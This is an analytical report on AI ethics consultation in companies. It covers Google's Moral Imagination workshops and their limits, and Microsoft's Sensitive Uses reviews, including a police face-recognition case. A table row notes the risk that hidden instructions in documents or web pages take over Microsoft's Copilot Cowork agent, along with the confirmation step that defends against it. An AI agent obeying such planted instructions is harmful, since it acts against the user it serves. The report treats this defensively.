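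Involving absent people would be harder. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares 56 guidance documents with what companies do, using a survey of 130 people who work on AI and interviews with ten of them. The guidance recommends involving outsiders so that affected communities have more power over the system and the public can scrutinise it, but the companies mostly involved people to make a product more valuable to customers or to comply with rules. On this evidence, a company that makes monitoring devices would readily hold a focus group with Helena's children but would have less reason to seek out Helena, who doesn't want the product.

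The survey participants volunteered, and three quarters came from a paid research panel, so the exact mix of motives may differ elsewhere, though the general pattern is unlikely to.

Companies also lack the academic habit of publishing a system's faults. The skin-disease team in Munich described its model's limitations in a paper, where reviewers expect such a section and it doesn't hurt a scientist's reputation. An ethicist embedded in a company could write the same description, but the company's lawyers and marketing staff would have a say in whether it was published. The ethicist's contract would need to settle this before the work starts, because the company may be less willing to publish the limitations once it knows what they are.

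## Google: workshops that teach engineers to deliberate

Google tried a shorter form of ethics consultation that could reach many more people than an embedded ethicist, who spends months with one team. Between 2019 and 2025 its staff ran more than 70 workshops for about 1,000 participants, in which product and research teams practised discussing the ethics of their own work. The facilitators mostly ask questions, and they want the engineers to continue such discussions without them.

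The programme is called Moral Imagination, a term from the business ethicist Patricia Werhane. It means noticing that one's own view of a decision is limited, and imagining other views that reveal new options or reasons. One of its creators, Ben Zevenbergen, practised as a technology lawyer before he took up philosophy. In *From Lab to Lifeworld*, Zevenbergen (2025) recalled that on his first day at Google, the head of machine learning told him she knew the company needed ethicists but didn't know what they did. She gave him 6 to 12 months to try as many projects as he could, and planned to write his job description from whatever worked.

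### Why the workshops are for whole teams

*Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023) bases its case for workshops on how Google works. Small teams there are free to choose a problem and a way of solving it, sometimes within weeks, before they take a proposal to managers. The law gives them little guidance, because technology changes faster than legislators can write rules. Google's review boards mostly see a product at a late stage. Its ethics courses teach individuals, who then have to persuade colleagues who haven't taken them.

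Zevenbergen described what happens when engineers work on something for two years and an ethicist they have never worked with turns it down just before launch. They feel they have wasted two years of their careers and aren't keen to work with ethicists again.

Waiting for engineers to bring up ethics themselves doesn't work well either. Lange and colleagues' 2026 paper on epistemic trust cites research in engineering laboratories where people talked openly about technical matters but almost never started an ethical discussion unprompted. Engineers may still care about ethics. According to Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy that hosted a talk by Zevenbergen in 2023, technologists were generally eager to discuss responsibility but lacked a shared vocabulary, the time and a place to do it.

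These are good reasons to start early, but they don't show that the early conversation has to be a workshop, or that teams should be free to skip it, as they are at Google.

### The four steps of a workshop

A workshop starts with a request, usually from a team lead or product manager. A facilitator meets that person to learn about the project, agree on aims and find out whether the rest of the team wants to take part. The workshop lasts one or two days, or 8 to 12 hours spread over a week, and works best with 8 to 16 people.

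The 2023 paper divides a workshop into four steps. The first is *reflection*, in which the team identifies its own values. Facilitators ask people why they work on this team rather than another and write down the answers. After a short lesson on what ethical values are, they show the team the answers on a large sheet and ask people to label the values they see. Teams typically find 40 to 60, then spend up to an hour arguing about which four or five should guide the project.

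The argument can reveal that people mean different things by the same word. In one exercise, the facilitators chart possible meanings of "privacy", and participants point to their own view. One person may see it as control over their information, another as being left alone, and a third as something a whole society needs in order to function. A team that had only written "we value privacy" in a planning document might not discover these differences until two engineers had built incompatible features.

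*Expansion* comes next, and its main exercise is the technomoral scenario, a story about a possible future in which a new technology causes ethical trouble. Some science-fiction writers employed by Google met the facilitators weekly to help write these stories. Each story extends the logic of the team's technology 5 or 10 years into the future and ends on a cliffhanger. Participants then argue in character. Facilitators usually give people the roles they find least comfortable, so that they have to construct arguments they wouldn't normally make. In other exercises, participants consider whose views the team has never heard and what kinds of harm the product might do.

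By the end of the discussion, participants have typically identified about 20 conflicts arising from four or five guiding values. In *evaluation*, the team learns to reason about these conflicts. Facilitators briefly present moral theories as different ways of looking at a problem and explain ideas such as weighing one value against another. Participants answer arguments from several points of view and try to agree on a solution.

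Zevenbergen's example is a retrospective on a Google image generator. Users who asked it for a picture of the US founding fathers got a group of men of different skin colours. The facilitators drew an empty chart with diversity on one axis and historical accuracy on the other, so that people could point to a position and say what the software would have to do there. As Zevenbergen remembers it, they settled somewhere in the middle, where the software would still aim for diversity but give more weight to accuracy when a request was clearly historical. The exercise turned a political argument into a question about how the software should handle different requests.

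The last step is *action*. The team writes "responsibility objectives", which are specific things it commits to investigate, change or check. Facilitators encourage teams to put these in documents they already use to plan their work, such as product requirements or quarterly goals. Other results include new questions for user research and new measures of product success.

In the 2026 paper, Lange and colleagues describe the workshop as having three phases, with the scenario in the first. The content is much the same.

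### One scenario played out

The scenarios for real teams are tailored to their projects, and Google has not published them. But *Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange et al., 2024) includes a complete example with instructions for facilitators.

The year is 2034. Intentional Rain Research, a company in Dublin, has learned to steer rain clouds by changing atmospheric pressure. A machine-learning model chooses where to change the pressure. With support from the United Nations, the company sends rain to Dryland, a country where drought and wildfires have displaced thousands of people, and the world celebrates.

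Six weeks later, the press reports three problems. The heavy rain has washed away topsoil in Dryland, so its fields yield less. Rainfall has dropped steeply to the south-east. In neighbouring Beeland, honeybees are dying off and harvests are suffering. The company can't explain what happened, because that would require understanding both the weather and its own model. Beeland's president tells an emergency hearing, "We. Do. Not. Consent."

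The facilitator reads the story aloud without passing judgement on anyone in it. Participants then choose one of five roles and prepare an opening statement for a mock public hearing, along with questions for the other groups:

- **Beeland's farmers** describe the damage and press politicians to put it right.
- **Environmental activists** speak about climate change and biodiversity.
- **Journalists** ask whom the company consulted before it acted.
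- **The company's engineers** explain the choices they made.
- **A United Nations spokesperson** has to account for backing the project.

After the hearing, the participants come out of character to discuss it. The facilitator asks which moments stood out, what mattered most to each group, where the groups' aims matched or clashed, and what each group should do now. The facilitator also asks whether the groups are obliged to do those things, and why.

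According to the written analysis for facilitators, neither country had a democratic say in the technology, nobody tested it at a small scale before using it on a whole region, and Dryland's farmers now depend for their living on a company whose interests may differ from theirs.

A team building something similar would turn these points into responsibility objectives. It might commit to holding the first trial in a single valley and ending it if soil loss passes a set limit. It might also arrange to interview farmers in the next valley before the trial starts, and assign someone to count bees before and after. An engineer could put each of these tasks in a plan with a name and a date, while a general commitment to "respect the interests of affected communities" would be much easier to agree to and to forget.

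The choice of roles can affect what participants conclude. Nobody in the hearing speaks for Dryland, the country that pleaded for help and then lost its topsoil. The activists may mention it, but a Dryland farmer might say that poor harvests are better than none and that the company should fix the system and keep the rain coming. Without that view, the participants could easily conclude that the project should stop. Keeling and colleagues point out that different combinations of roles bring out different considerations, so a facilitator who never expresses an opinion still influences the discussion by choosing the roles.

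Engineers also play the farmers in the hearing, guessing what a farmer would say. This may be enough to show a team that it has overlooked someone, but the team can't learn from it what that person wants. In the expansion step, the team therefore lists whose views it needs and plans how to collect them. The step's value depends on whether the team then talks to those people, and nobody has published how often that happened.

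### What epistemic trust consists of

According to Lange and colleagues, whether a team took the workshops seriously or dismissed them depended on epistemic trust, or how credible the team found the workshop, its content and the people running it. In their account, the way facilitators design a workshop affects how much participants trust it. That trust makes participants willing to speak openly and change their minds, which leads to better reasoning and firmer commitments.

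They divide epistemic trust into five dimensions, each with signs that an observer could look for.

| Dimension | What participants have to believe | An observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The discussion is about their actual work | They mention the workshop in later technical discussions |
| Inclusivity | Anyone can disagree without paying for it | Junior members say things of substance |
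| Agency | They are doing the ethical thinking themselves | They call an issue "our responsibility", not management's |
| Authority | The facilitators know enough to be worth hearing | They accept challenges to their assumptions |
| Alignment | Ethics supports what the team is trying to do | They put the results into project documents |

The list rests on a distinction philosophers make between relying on someone and trusting them. Relevance and Authority are mainly reasons to rely on someone. An engineer can be sure that a facilitator understands the software and still suspect that everything said in the workshop will reach the engineer's manager. The other three dimensions are about goodwill and a shared purpose, which make it safe to admit a doubt.

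The five dimensions make a sensible checklist for planning a workshop. They are weaker as an explanation of success, because some of the signs of trust are also the results that trust is supposed to produce. If a team's follow-up work counts as evidence of Alignment, it is no surprise that teams with high Alignment follow up. To test the theory, a researcher would have to measure trust separately, for instance with a questionnaire at the end of the workshop, and then check whether it predicts what the team does months later.

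None of the dimensions assesses whether the facilitators give good advice, either. A facilitator who knew the technology well, let everyone speak and never questioned the product could score highly on most of the signs. Lange and colleagues warn that if facilitators win trust by endorsing a team's existing goals, the workshop may only make those goals look legitimate.

### How workshops fail

Lange and colleagues list 24 ways workshops lose participants' trust. Twenty of them each belong to one of the five dimensions, and the other four come from conflicts between dimensions.

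Workshops often fail to feel relevant because of the scenario. Engineers can't recognise their technology in a story set too far in the future, and a story set too close to the present doesn't show them anything new. In interviews, tailoring the scenario stood out as the most important factor in whether a workshop went well. Workshops also feel less relevant when participants think they are being judged. One question facilitators heard was "Are you going to block us for saying this?" This happened even though teams had volunteered, because a team lead can volunteer people who would rather not come.

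In one workshop, the discussion failed to include everyone. A senior manager spoke first and presented the ethical issues as justifications for decisions he had already made, and the junior engineers went quiet. He also posted his thoughts in the shared chat when everyone was supposed to be thinking alone. The facilitators changed the next exercise so that everyone wrote down their answers before anyone spoke, and they invited junior members by name to contribute. By the afternoon, those members were raising concerns that contradicted the manager.

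Friendliness can cause a similar problem. Some teams that worked well together had shallow ethical discussions because they agreed quickly and nobody wanted to spoil the mood.

One Agency failure is passing responsibility to somebody else. Facilitators noted phrases such as "that's a policy decision" and "legal would need to weigh in", and they advise bringing the discussion back to what the team can influence. This is useful advice, but such phrases aren't always excuses. If a vice president decides whether the product collects location data, an engineer who says so is being accurate. The facilitators then need to find out who makes the decision and how the team can reach them, because a change of attitude won't be enough.

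Facilitators can lose their authority by making a single technical mistake. Halfway through a workshop with an experienced team, the lead facilitator made an error about how the team's system was built. People exchanged glances and withdrew from the discussion. A second facilitator with a stronger technical background admitted the error, then explained how the ethical point still applied to the actual system. The team rejoined the discussion and found risks specific to its own design. In other workshops, the facilitators never recovered from such a mistake.

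Alignment fails most damagingly when teams don't use the results after the workshop. Lange and colleagues found that teams that put their objectives into their planning documents kept discussing them, while workshops that ended in general conversation usually had little lasting effect. Teams near a launch tended to postpone the workshop, although that is when a rushed decision can do the most harm.

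The four failures that come from conflicts between dimensions are harder to fix, because solving one problem can worsen another. A facilitator with a strong technical background is credible to engineers but may accept their view of the problem without question. Calling on quiet people gave them a chance to speak but sometimes produced only short, reluctant answers. A facilitator who presents ethics as good for the product will find it harder to argue later that the product is a bad idea.

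### Nine principles for facilitators

From these failures, Lange and colleagues derive nine design principles.

| Principle | What it means in practice | A failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual tailoring | Base the scenario on the team's own features and users | The team can't see its work in the story |
| Non-adversarial framing | Make clear that the workshop is not a review | People think they are on trial |
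| Dual-expertise facilitation | Use facilitators who know both ethics and the technology, or pair them up | A technical error destroys credibility |
| Structured voice distribution | Collect written answers first and invite dissent | Senior people dominate |
| Deliberative ownership | Let the team do the thinking and adapt the plan to its needs | The team waits to hear the right answer |
| Benevolent challenge | Question assumptions, and admit your own limits | People hear a question as an attack |
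| Goal transparency | Agree on aims beforehand and discuss any differences | The team expected something else |
| Artefact integration | Put commitments into existing planning documents | Insights disappear after the workshop |
| Scenario method framing | Explain why adults are being asked to role-play | Participants find the exercise silly |

Several of these would improve almost any meeting. Artefact integration is probably the most useful for other forms of ethics consultation, because the start-ups that Digital Catapult advised also had trouble knowing what to do after a good conversation. However, Lange and colleagues warn that teams can narrow a commitment to fit the planning document. For example, "find out whether this product should exist" doesn't fit easily among quarterly goals, so a team may write "run a user survey" instead.

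Letting a team own its deliberation sometimes means abandoning the workshop plan. One product team, in the middle of a major change to its technology, found the exercises as rigid as a checklist. The facilitators stopped and asked which technical problem worried people most. The answer exposed a conflict the team had been avoiding, between handling more users and treating them fairly. The team spent the rest of the session on it and left with revised objectives for its next development cycle. A printed checklist could have included an item on scale and fairness, but the facilitators were able to see that the team had lost interest and change the session.

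### How strong the evidence is

Google has used the Moral Imagination method, but evidence that the method has been tested is harder to find. *From Lab to Lifeworld* (2025), Berkeley Lab's article about a talk Zevenbergen gave there, describes it as "tried and tested."

The 2026 paper draws on facilitators' notes, records of the meetings held after each workshop, the objectives teams wrote, and interviews with facilitators and some participants. Benjamin Lange, its lead author, observed 10 workshops. The researchers studied the best-documented workshops closely, then checked whether the same patterns appeared in the others. They also looked for incidents that didn't fit their categories and revised the categories to account for them.

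This is careful work, but the people who analysed the workshops had mostly designed or run them. All seven were employees or visiting researchers at Google while they worked on the programme, and three still own shares in Google's parent company as part of their pay. They acknowledge that they can't rule out self-serving bias, and they call their findings hypotheses.

The bias probably affects the failures less than the successes, because facilitators have little reason to invent a story in which one of them misunderstood the system and participants disengaged. So it's fairly believable that the listed failures happen, although the researchers don't say in how many workshops each one occurred. The claim that the nine principles prevent these failures is weaker, because nobody has compared workshops that followed a principle with workshops that didn't.

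The workshops' successes are hard to interpret because teams volunteered. A team that asks for a two-day ethics workshop already cares about the subject and might have changed its product without one. Similarly, teams that wrote their objectives into their planning documents kept discussing them, but the most committed teams would be the most likely to do both. There is no data on teams that never signed up, which may include those whose products most needed a workshop.

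According to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, a 2022 pilot held by video with 248 employees in 23 teams led to deeper, ongoing ethics consultations on product development. That would be valuable, because it would mean a short workshop made teams ask for more advice. But Google's claim adds little, because the company doesn't report how many teams asked for more advice or what they changed.

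In 2023 Lange and colleagues wrote that a research project to measure the programme's effectiveness was under way. Three years later, they reported that they had not formally evaluated its outcomes, and that nobody had systematically checked whether teams carried out their objectives.

### What a study with outcomes would measure

The programme could have run a fair test with little extra work. If 70 teams had asked for a workshop, it could have randomly chosen half to get one immediately and half to get one a year later. Since every team volunteered, the two halves should care about ethics to a similar degree, and the teams that waited would still get their workshop. A third group could have worked through a checklist alone, to show whether the facilitators add anything to a tool.

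The researchers could then measure several things:

- **Trust,** with a questionnaire on the five dimensions on the day the workshop ends.
- **Participation,** by recording how much each person spoke, and whether junior members disagreed with senior ones.
- **Follow-through,** by checking after six and twelve months which objectives the team had met, changed or dropped.
- **Product changes,** by having people who don't know which group a team was in compare design documents from before and after.

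Lange and colleagues suggest some of this themselves. They want to find ways to measure the five dimensions and see whether the measurements predict later decisions, test individual principles in controlled comparisons, and follow teams over time. They also ask whether other methods, such as the STIR conversations in laboratories, fail in the same ways.

Someone outside the team would have to judge how demanding each objective was, not just count the completed ones. Otherwise a team could commit to "discuss fairness every quarter", do it, and change nothing.

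Google also has data that few companies could match. By 2022 it had carried out thousands of AI Principles reviews, each ending in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. Researchers could use these reviews to check whether teams that had attended a workshop arrived with fewer serious problems. They would need to interpret the result carefully, since a team that has learned the language of ethics may also be better at presenting a bad product to reviewers.

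The small number of teams would limit what such a study could detect. For example, 30 per cent of the waiting teams might make an ethically important change to their design anyway. With 35 teams in each group, the researchers would then have a good chance of detecting the workshop's effect only if more than about 60 per cent of the attending teams made such a change. The study could miss a smaller benefit. To include enough teams, it would need to run for several years or across several companies, and it still couldn't show how a compulsory workshop would work.

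### Decisions made above the team

Zevenbergen's favourite cases involved teams that wanted "ammunition to say no". A vice president might suggest exploring an idea the team thought was unethical, and the facilitators would spend a week with the team working out how to justify refusing.

This helps because one engineer who feels uneasy about a project is easy to overrule, and in the fairness checklist studies, people worried that speaking up would hurt their careers. A whole team that can explain whom the project would harm, and why that outweighs the benefits, is harder to ignore. But Zevenbergen doesn't say how any vice president responded, and having good arguments doesn't give a team the right to refuse.

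Other decisions are made outside the team's deliberations. Zevenbergen said that somebody turned up the image generator's diversity setting after the ethics reviews and before the launch. In another case, a corporate restructuring changed a project shortly after the team had written its objectives, and the team eventually shelved them. Neighbouring teams remained interested in the presentation and internal website it had made about the ethical issues. Lange and colleagues count this interest as a sign of the workshop's resilience, which is generous, since the objectives were the part meant to change the product.

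Google's reviewers can refuse a launch, which a workshop can't do, and a council of senior leaders makes the final decision on new applications that might affect several product areas. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes how concerns about the Imagen and Parti image generators led the company to block pictures of people at first, even in internal tests. Google then decided not to release Imagen to the public, partly because the model reproduced social stereotypes. A team relying on persuasion could not have been sure of getting such a decision.

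The workshop and the review could support each other. Lange and colleagues expect participants to make better use of review boards because they will have already identified their risks. But if facilitators passed their notes to the reviewers, people would stop talking freely, as the question about being blocked suggests. It would be better to let the team choose which concerns to send to the reviewers, and to require a manager who goes ahead anyway to give written reasons. Doctors who decline an ethics consultant's advice are similarly supposed to explain themselves. The reviewers would also need to recheck any setting changed after approval.

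On the conflict between ethics and profit, Zevenbergen argues that Google earns money when people use its products, that people use them because they trust the company, and that unethical products destroy that trust. He admitted that the argument is weaker for huge companies whose users have few alternatives. It is weaker still for people who were never users. Beeland's farmers, for example, aren't customers, so they can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere.

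Lange and colleagues accept that workshops can't settle conflicts between commercial pressure and social values. They call epistemic trust within teams necessary but not sufficient for responsible innovation. Even "necessary" may be too strong, because a rule against realistic human faces in pictures works whether or not the engineers respect the people who wrote it. Trust matters most for the many choices that no rule covers and no reviewer sees, which is also where Google's teams have the most freedom.

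### Whether the programme continues

Google doesn't appear to have announced an end to the workshops or plans for more. The published counts suggest they became less frequent. Google reported more than 34 groups by the end of 2022, and Lange and colleagues reported more than 50 workshops by October 2023 and more than 70 by 2025. If these figures are comparable, the programme ran at least about 15 workshops in the ten months to October 2023, but only about 20 in the next two years.

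The team has also partly dispersed. Three of the seven researchers behind the 2026 paper did their work "while at Google", and Lange is at a university in Munich. Two others remain at Google and one is at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Zevenbergen said at the end of his 2025 talk that it was time to leave the company. He was starting a venture to explore similar methods for science-based companies in Europe. Stanford lists him among its 2026 fellows in ethics and technology.

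According to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, which summarises a report in *WIRED*, the founder of the central office that reviewed Google's AI products left the role in early 2024. The office's future was uncertain, although it had carried out more than 500 reviews the year before. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes seven layers of AI governance (research, policies, testing, mitigation, launch review, monitoring and governance forums), which do not include workshops for product teams.

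Any company can run the exercise, even if Google's programme ends, because the rain scenario and its instructions are available under an open licence. But Google's trained facilitators lost their audience over a technical mistake, let a manager take over and had to abandon their agenda halfway through, though they could recover at least some of the time. A team working only from the printed instructions will probably meet the same problems without anyone trained to handle them.

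## Microsoft: a central office that reviews and advises

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI both advises on AI projects and reviews them. Google splits these jobs between the staff who run its ethics workshops, who can't refuse a launch, and separate reviewers who can. The Microsoft office runs the Sensitive Uses programme, which helps employees with the company's riskiest AI projects and sets conditions that the projects must meet. Microsoft has also told some teams not to go ahead.

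### What counts as a sensitive use

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a project needs a Sensitive Uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- **Affect someone's legal status or life opportunities.** Software that decides which patients get care first could do this.
- **Cause serious physical or psychological injury.** A factory's safety alarm could do this by failing.
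- **Restrict human rights.** Cameras that analyse crowds in public places could discourage people from protesting.

The bank's lending software from earlier sections would need a review, because a refused loan can stop someone from buying a home. The criteria include misuse, so a team that sells software for counting shoppers has to report it if it is foreseeable that police will use it to count protesters.

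Microsoft also keeps a list of restricted uses, defined in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) as uses that carry specific limits on development or deployment. The company added to the list when the European Union banned practices such as social scoring. A fixed rule suits these cases better than a conversation because nobody has to repeat the same argument with every new team.

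### One customer, three requests

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page for other companies, gives the fullest example of a review. A law enforcement agency wanted face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and confirm who prisoners were as they moved around inside. A Microsoft employee submitted all three uses through a central tool, which sent them to the local Responsible AI Champ, an employee who promotes the company's AI rules in their own part of the business.

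The Champ gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI, the sales team and the customer, assessed the effects on people, and looked for past cases. If an earlier decision covered a similar situation, it could guide the new one. If none did, or the case needed more expertise, the Champ took it to a working group of Aether, a committee that advised Microsoft's senior leaders on AI. The hardest cases could go up to those leaders.

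The working group decided each of the three requests separately. It refused to support the traffic stops because neither the technology nor the safeguards around it were mature enough to limit the harm when the software made mistakes. Microsoft explained this to the customer, who dropped the idea. The group allowed a trial of the two prison uses, provided that people kept control of the system and that the customer trained its staff, exchanged feedback with Microsoft, and came back to Microsoft before using the software for anything else.

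The traffic stops were worse because even a small error rate could lead police to detain mostly innocent people. Suppose the software wrongly flags one innocent driver in 1,000, and police scan 10,000 drivers, two of whom are wanted. It will flag about ten innocent people and at most two wanted ones. A prison already knows who is supposed to be inside, and a mistake there is easier to correct. But the conditions don't address whether prisoners agree to be scanned. They can hardly refuse, and Microsoft doesn't mention anyone asking them about it.

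The answer to a checklist item such as "Is this face recognition for law enforcement?" would have been the same for all three uses. The reviewers could distinguish between them because they considered where each would take place and what an error would lead to.

Past cases also help advisers treat similar cases alike, but precedents about AI can go out of date. A refusal based on error rates should lapse once the software is accurate enough, while one based on people's right to walk around without being identified should not. Reviewers therefore need to record the reason for each decision as well as the result.

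The example shows an earlier structure, and a specialist team now handles these cases. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft said in 2023 it had declined a California police request for real-time face recognition, which may be the same case.

### How a case reaches the reviewers now

Microsoft's 2022 rules required every AI team to complete an impact assessment, which included prompts for deciding whether the system was a sensitive use. Teams had to update the assessment at least once a year, whenever they added an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

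Employees now answer a few factual questions, and a tool uses their answers to direct them to the relevant requirements. This is a sensible change because an engineer may not know whether a product threatens the right to assembly, but will know whether it has a camera and who is buying it.

Sensitive cases then go to a team whose members have backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, law, public policy, social science and several other fields, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The report doesn't list philosophy among these fields. For complicated cases, the team can consult a panel of colleagues who know about subjects such as human rights and privacy. A review ends with requirements that often go beyond the company's general rules.

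Microsoft has described four recent reviews in some detail.

| Product | A risk the teams identified | A protection in the product |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiologist's report | The draft doesn't match the radiologist's findings | It is off by default, and a radiologist must approve each draft before it enters a patient's record |
| Copilot Voice, a spoken chatbot | It imitates a real person's voice | The system blocks speech that strays too far from the voices on offer |
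| Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and books meetings | Hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of it | It asks before sending or changing anything, unless the user has already given permission |
| Copilot Health, which answers medical questions | It answers without knowing enough about the user | It asks follow-up questions |

Copilot Health's follow-up questions address a problem that ordinary accuracy tests could miss. A user might ask about a sore calf without mentioning a recent long flight, which makes a blood clot more likely. A reply about muscle strain could then be dangerous even if everything in it were correct.

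It's hard to know how much credit the reviewers deserve. More than 250 clinicians helped test Copilot Health, and any of them might have suggested follow-up questions. The evidence that the reviewers made a difference is strongest for Smart Impression, because Microsoft presents that product's protections as a response to requirements from the Sensitive Uses team. But many makers of medical software would want a doctor to sign off on a draft even without such requirements.

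The sign-off may also protect patients less than it appears to. By the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. Microsoft treats this as a sign of quality, and it may be one, but busy doctors might also approve drafts without reading them closely. Microsoft could test this by putting known errors into drafts and counting how many the radiologists catch.

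### Nearly two reviews every working day

Microsoft carried out more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews from July 2025 to June 2026, or nearly two per working day. Over the same period it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about ten per working day. Some products may appear in both totals.

The time available for each case depends on the number of reviewers, which Microsoft doesn't give. Ten people who each spent 220 days a year only on Sensitive Uses cases would have about five working days for each of the 450 cases, and twenty people would have about ten. The real figure is probably lower, because the reviewers also write guidance on new technologies. If the same ten people handled the 2,500 generative AI releases instead, they would have less than a day for each, though in practice experts from several teams share that work.

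Five days is probably about as much as Loomi got from its advisers in a year, and much less than an embedded ethicist gives a project. The time also varies widely around that average. A case with a clear precedent might take an hour, and a new kind of medical product could take weeks.

The workload is growing quickly. Microsoft has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. About 1,450 of those came before July 2025, an average of somewhat over 200 a year, and the latest year's total is about twice that average. Unless the number of reviewers has also doubled, they now have less time for each case, and Microsoft has to rely more on automatic routing and past decisions.

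More than 30 per cent of the latest Sensitive Uses cases concerned AI agents or other software that acts with some autonomy, though in one summary Microsoft applies this figure to the generative AI releases instead. Nearly 30 per cent, or about 130 cases, involved custom systems, and nearly 30 of those were in healthcare and life sciences. Custom systems are harder to review in one respect, because reviewers have to judge what the customer will do as well as what the software can do.

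### The rewritten Responsible AI Standard

The Responsible AI Standard is Microsoft's internal rulebook for AI. The company wrote the first version in 2019 and published a revised one in 2022. It then added requirements for generative AI, and later separate guidance on subjects such as memory and agents. Over the past year, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the entire standard, and Microsoft checked the new structure against more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

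The new Standard has a Developer Chapter for AI that Microsoft builds and a Deployer Chapter for other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses or offers to the public. The Developer Chapter covers models, the platforms on which customers build their own systems, and finished applications. Each of these has core requirements that always apply, and scenario requirements apply only in particular circumstances, such as when a product includes an agent.

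One set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers AI that holds open-ended conversations and remembers its users, so it doesn't apply to a tool for sorting invoices. Teams building conversational AI of this kind must use techniques to stop the system from behaving too much like a person, set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, and give young people extra protection.

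Separate rules for each kind of product can be precise without being too strict for other products, which partly solves the problem that Morley and colleagues found in translational tools. Few companies have the resources to write so many rules and keep them up to date, but Microsoft does.

The Sensitive Uses team helps to write these rules. It looks for patterns in its cases and turns them into early guidance, which may later become company policy. In 2024 it drafted guidance on audio, image editing and agents. Since 2025 an Emerging Technologies programme has been responsible for examining new capabilities before they have a formal policy. Unlike most checklist authors, the people who write this guidance see hundreds of real products a year. This is a good reason for a company with its own rules to employ advisers too.

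### The people who bring cases in

The central office can't know about every project in a company as large as Microsoft, so it depends on a network. The Champs programme began in 2020 and has since added more senior roles. Lead Champs and Division Leads help each division apply the rules, and a corporate vice president is accountable for the result. These vice presidents sit on a Responsible AI Council that meets quarterly under Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer.

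Staff who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30 per cent of the Sensitive Uses cases in the latest year, and Microsoft says it has invested in preparing them to do so. Their role is important because they are the first to hear what a customer wants, but they also work for a part of the business that makes money by agreeing to customers' requests.

Champs are in a similar position. They can talk informally with colleagues long before a formal review, and they understand the product better than a visitor would. But they belong to the division that wants to launch it. Microsoft gives no information about whether Champs suffer for sending awkward cases to the central office, which matters more than how many Champs there are.

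Microsoft's general course in business conduct includes responsible AI, and 99 per cent of employees have completed the latest edition. The completion rate doesn't show whether a salesperson would recognise a sensitive use in a customer's email.

### Candour and authority

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team both offers what the company calls "hands-on counseling" and issues requirements, whereas Digital Catapult's advisers passed no judgement on start-ups, partly so that founders would speak freely. Credo AI's biography of Daniel Kluttz, the programme's leader, also lists consulting and oversight among the programme's tasks.

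Suppose a product team notices that its medical software works badly for older patients. If the team tells a reviewer, it may have to delay the launch for three more months of testing, which it might avoid by keeping quiet. An adviser without authority would give the team less reason to hide the problem, but the team could also ignore the advice and launch anyway.

Microsoft's process reduces the drawbacks of having the same office review and advise. Reviewers can have a product tested, so they don't have to rely on what its team admits. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, worked with the reviewers on Copilot Cowork, and both internal and external testers probed Copilot Voice. If testers are likely to find a fault, a team gains little by hiding it. Teams can also get guidance on a new technology before they have a launch date to protect.

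Tests are less useful for facts about people. They can't show that a manager has promised a customer a feature the reviewers would refuse, or that the buyer of a staff-scheduling tool really wants to identify union organisers. Reviewers need someone to tell them these things.

One way to encourage that would be to treat problems differently depending on whether the team discloses them. If the team raises a problem itself, the team and the reviewers could work on it together, with a realistic deadline. If the team conceals a problem, that could count as a reason to refuse the launch. Honest teams would still lose some time, but less than teams caught concealing a problem.

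There is no published evidence on how candid Microsoft's teams are. The factual questions at the start of the process are an obvious place to check, because a team's answers help determine which requirements apply. Microsoft could take a random sample of projects that did not get a Sensitive Uses review, have experts examine them from scratch, and count how many should have had one. Microsoft says it has added quality control to this first step but gives no results.

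When a product could injure people or restrict their rights, giving the adviser authority seems worth some loss of candour from the team. The police customer in the training example wanted all three uses, and a sales team had a reason to provide them. An adviser who could only make suggestions might well have lost the argument. For choices with smaller consequences, such as the wording of a privacy notice, a team probably gains more from an adviser it isn't afraid of. Microsoft could give that role to the Champs, as long as they don't also have to enforce rules on their colleagues.

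### What Microsoft doesn't publish

Microsoft reports how many cases it reviewed, but not how many it approved unchanged, approved with conditions or refused, or how many the teams withdrew. It also does not report how long the reviews took or how often teams met the conditions. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published figures whether the reviewers substantially changed most of the 450 projects or hardly any.

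A count of refusals alone would be misleading. Five refusals in a year might mean that early advice had fixed most of the problems, the reviewers were weak, or teams with bad ideas had stayed away. The full breakdown would be more useful, especially alongside a few anonymous descriptions of refused projects. Customer confidentiality justifies leaving out names but not totals.

The choice of examples has a similar problem. All four recent cases in the table ended with Microsoft releasing a product, so they show how reviewers improve products the company wants. The refusal in the traffic-stop case is more informative about the reviewers' independence, but it happened under the older structure.

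### The Israeli military's phone recordings

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use*, the newspaper described a system that captured millions of calls a day and let officers replay them. Leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much belonged to this unit.

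Less than three months earlier, Microsoft (2025) had announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. They had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. After the *Guardian*'s report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look again. In September Microsoft said it had found evidence for parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

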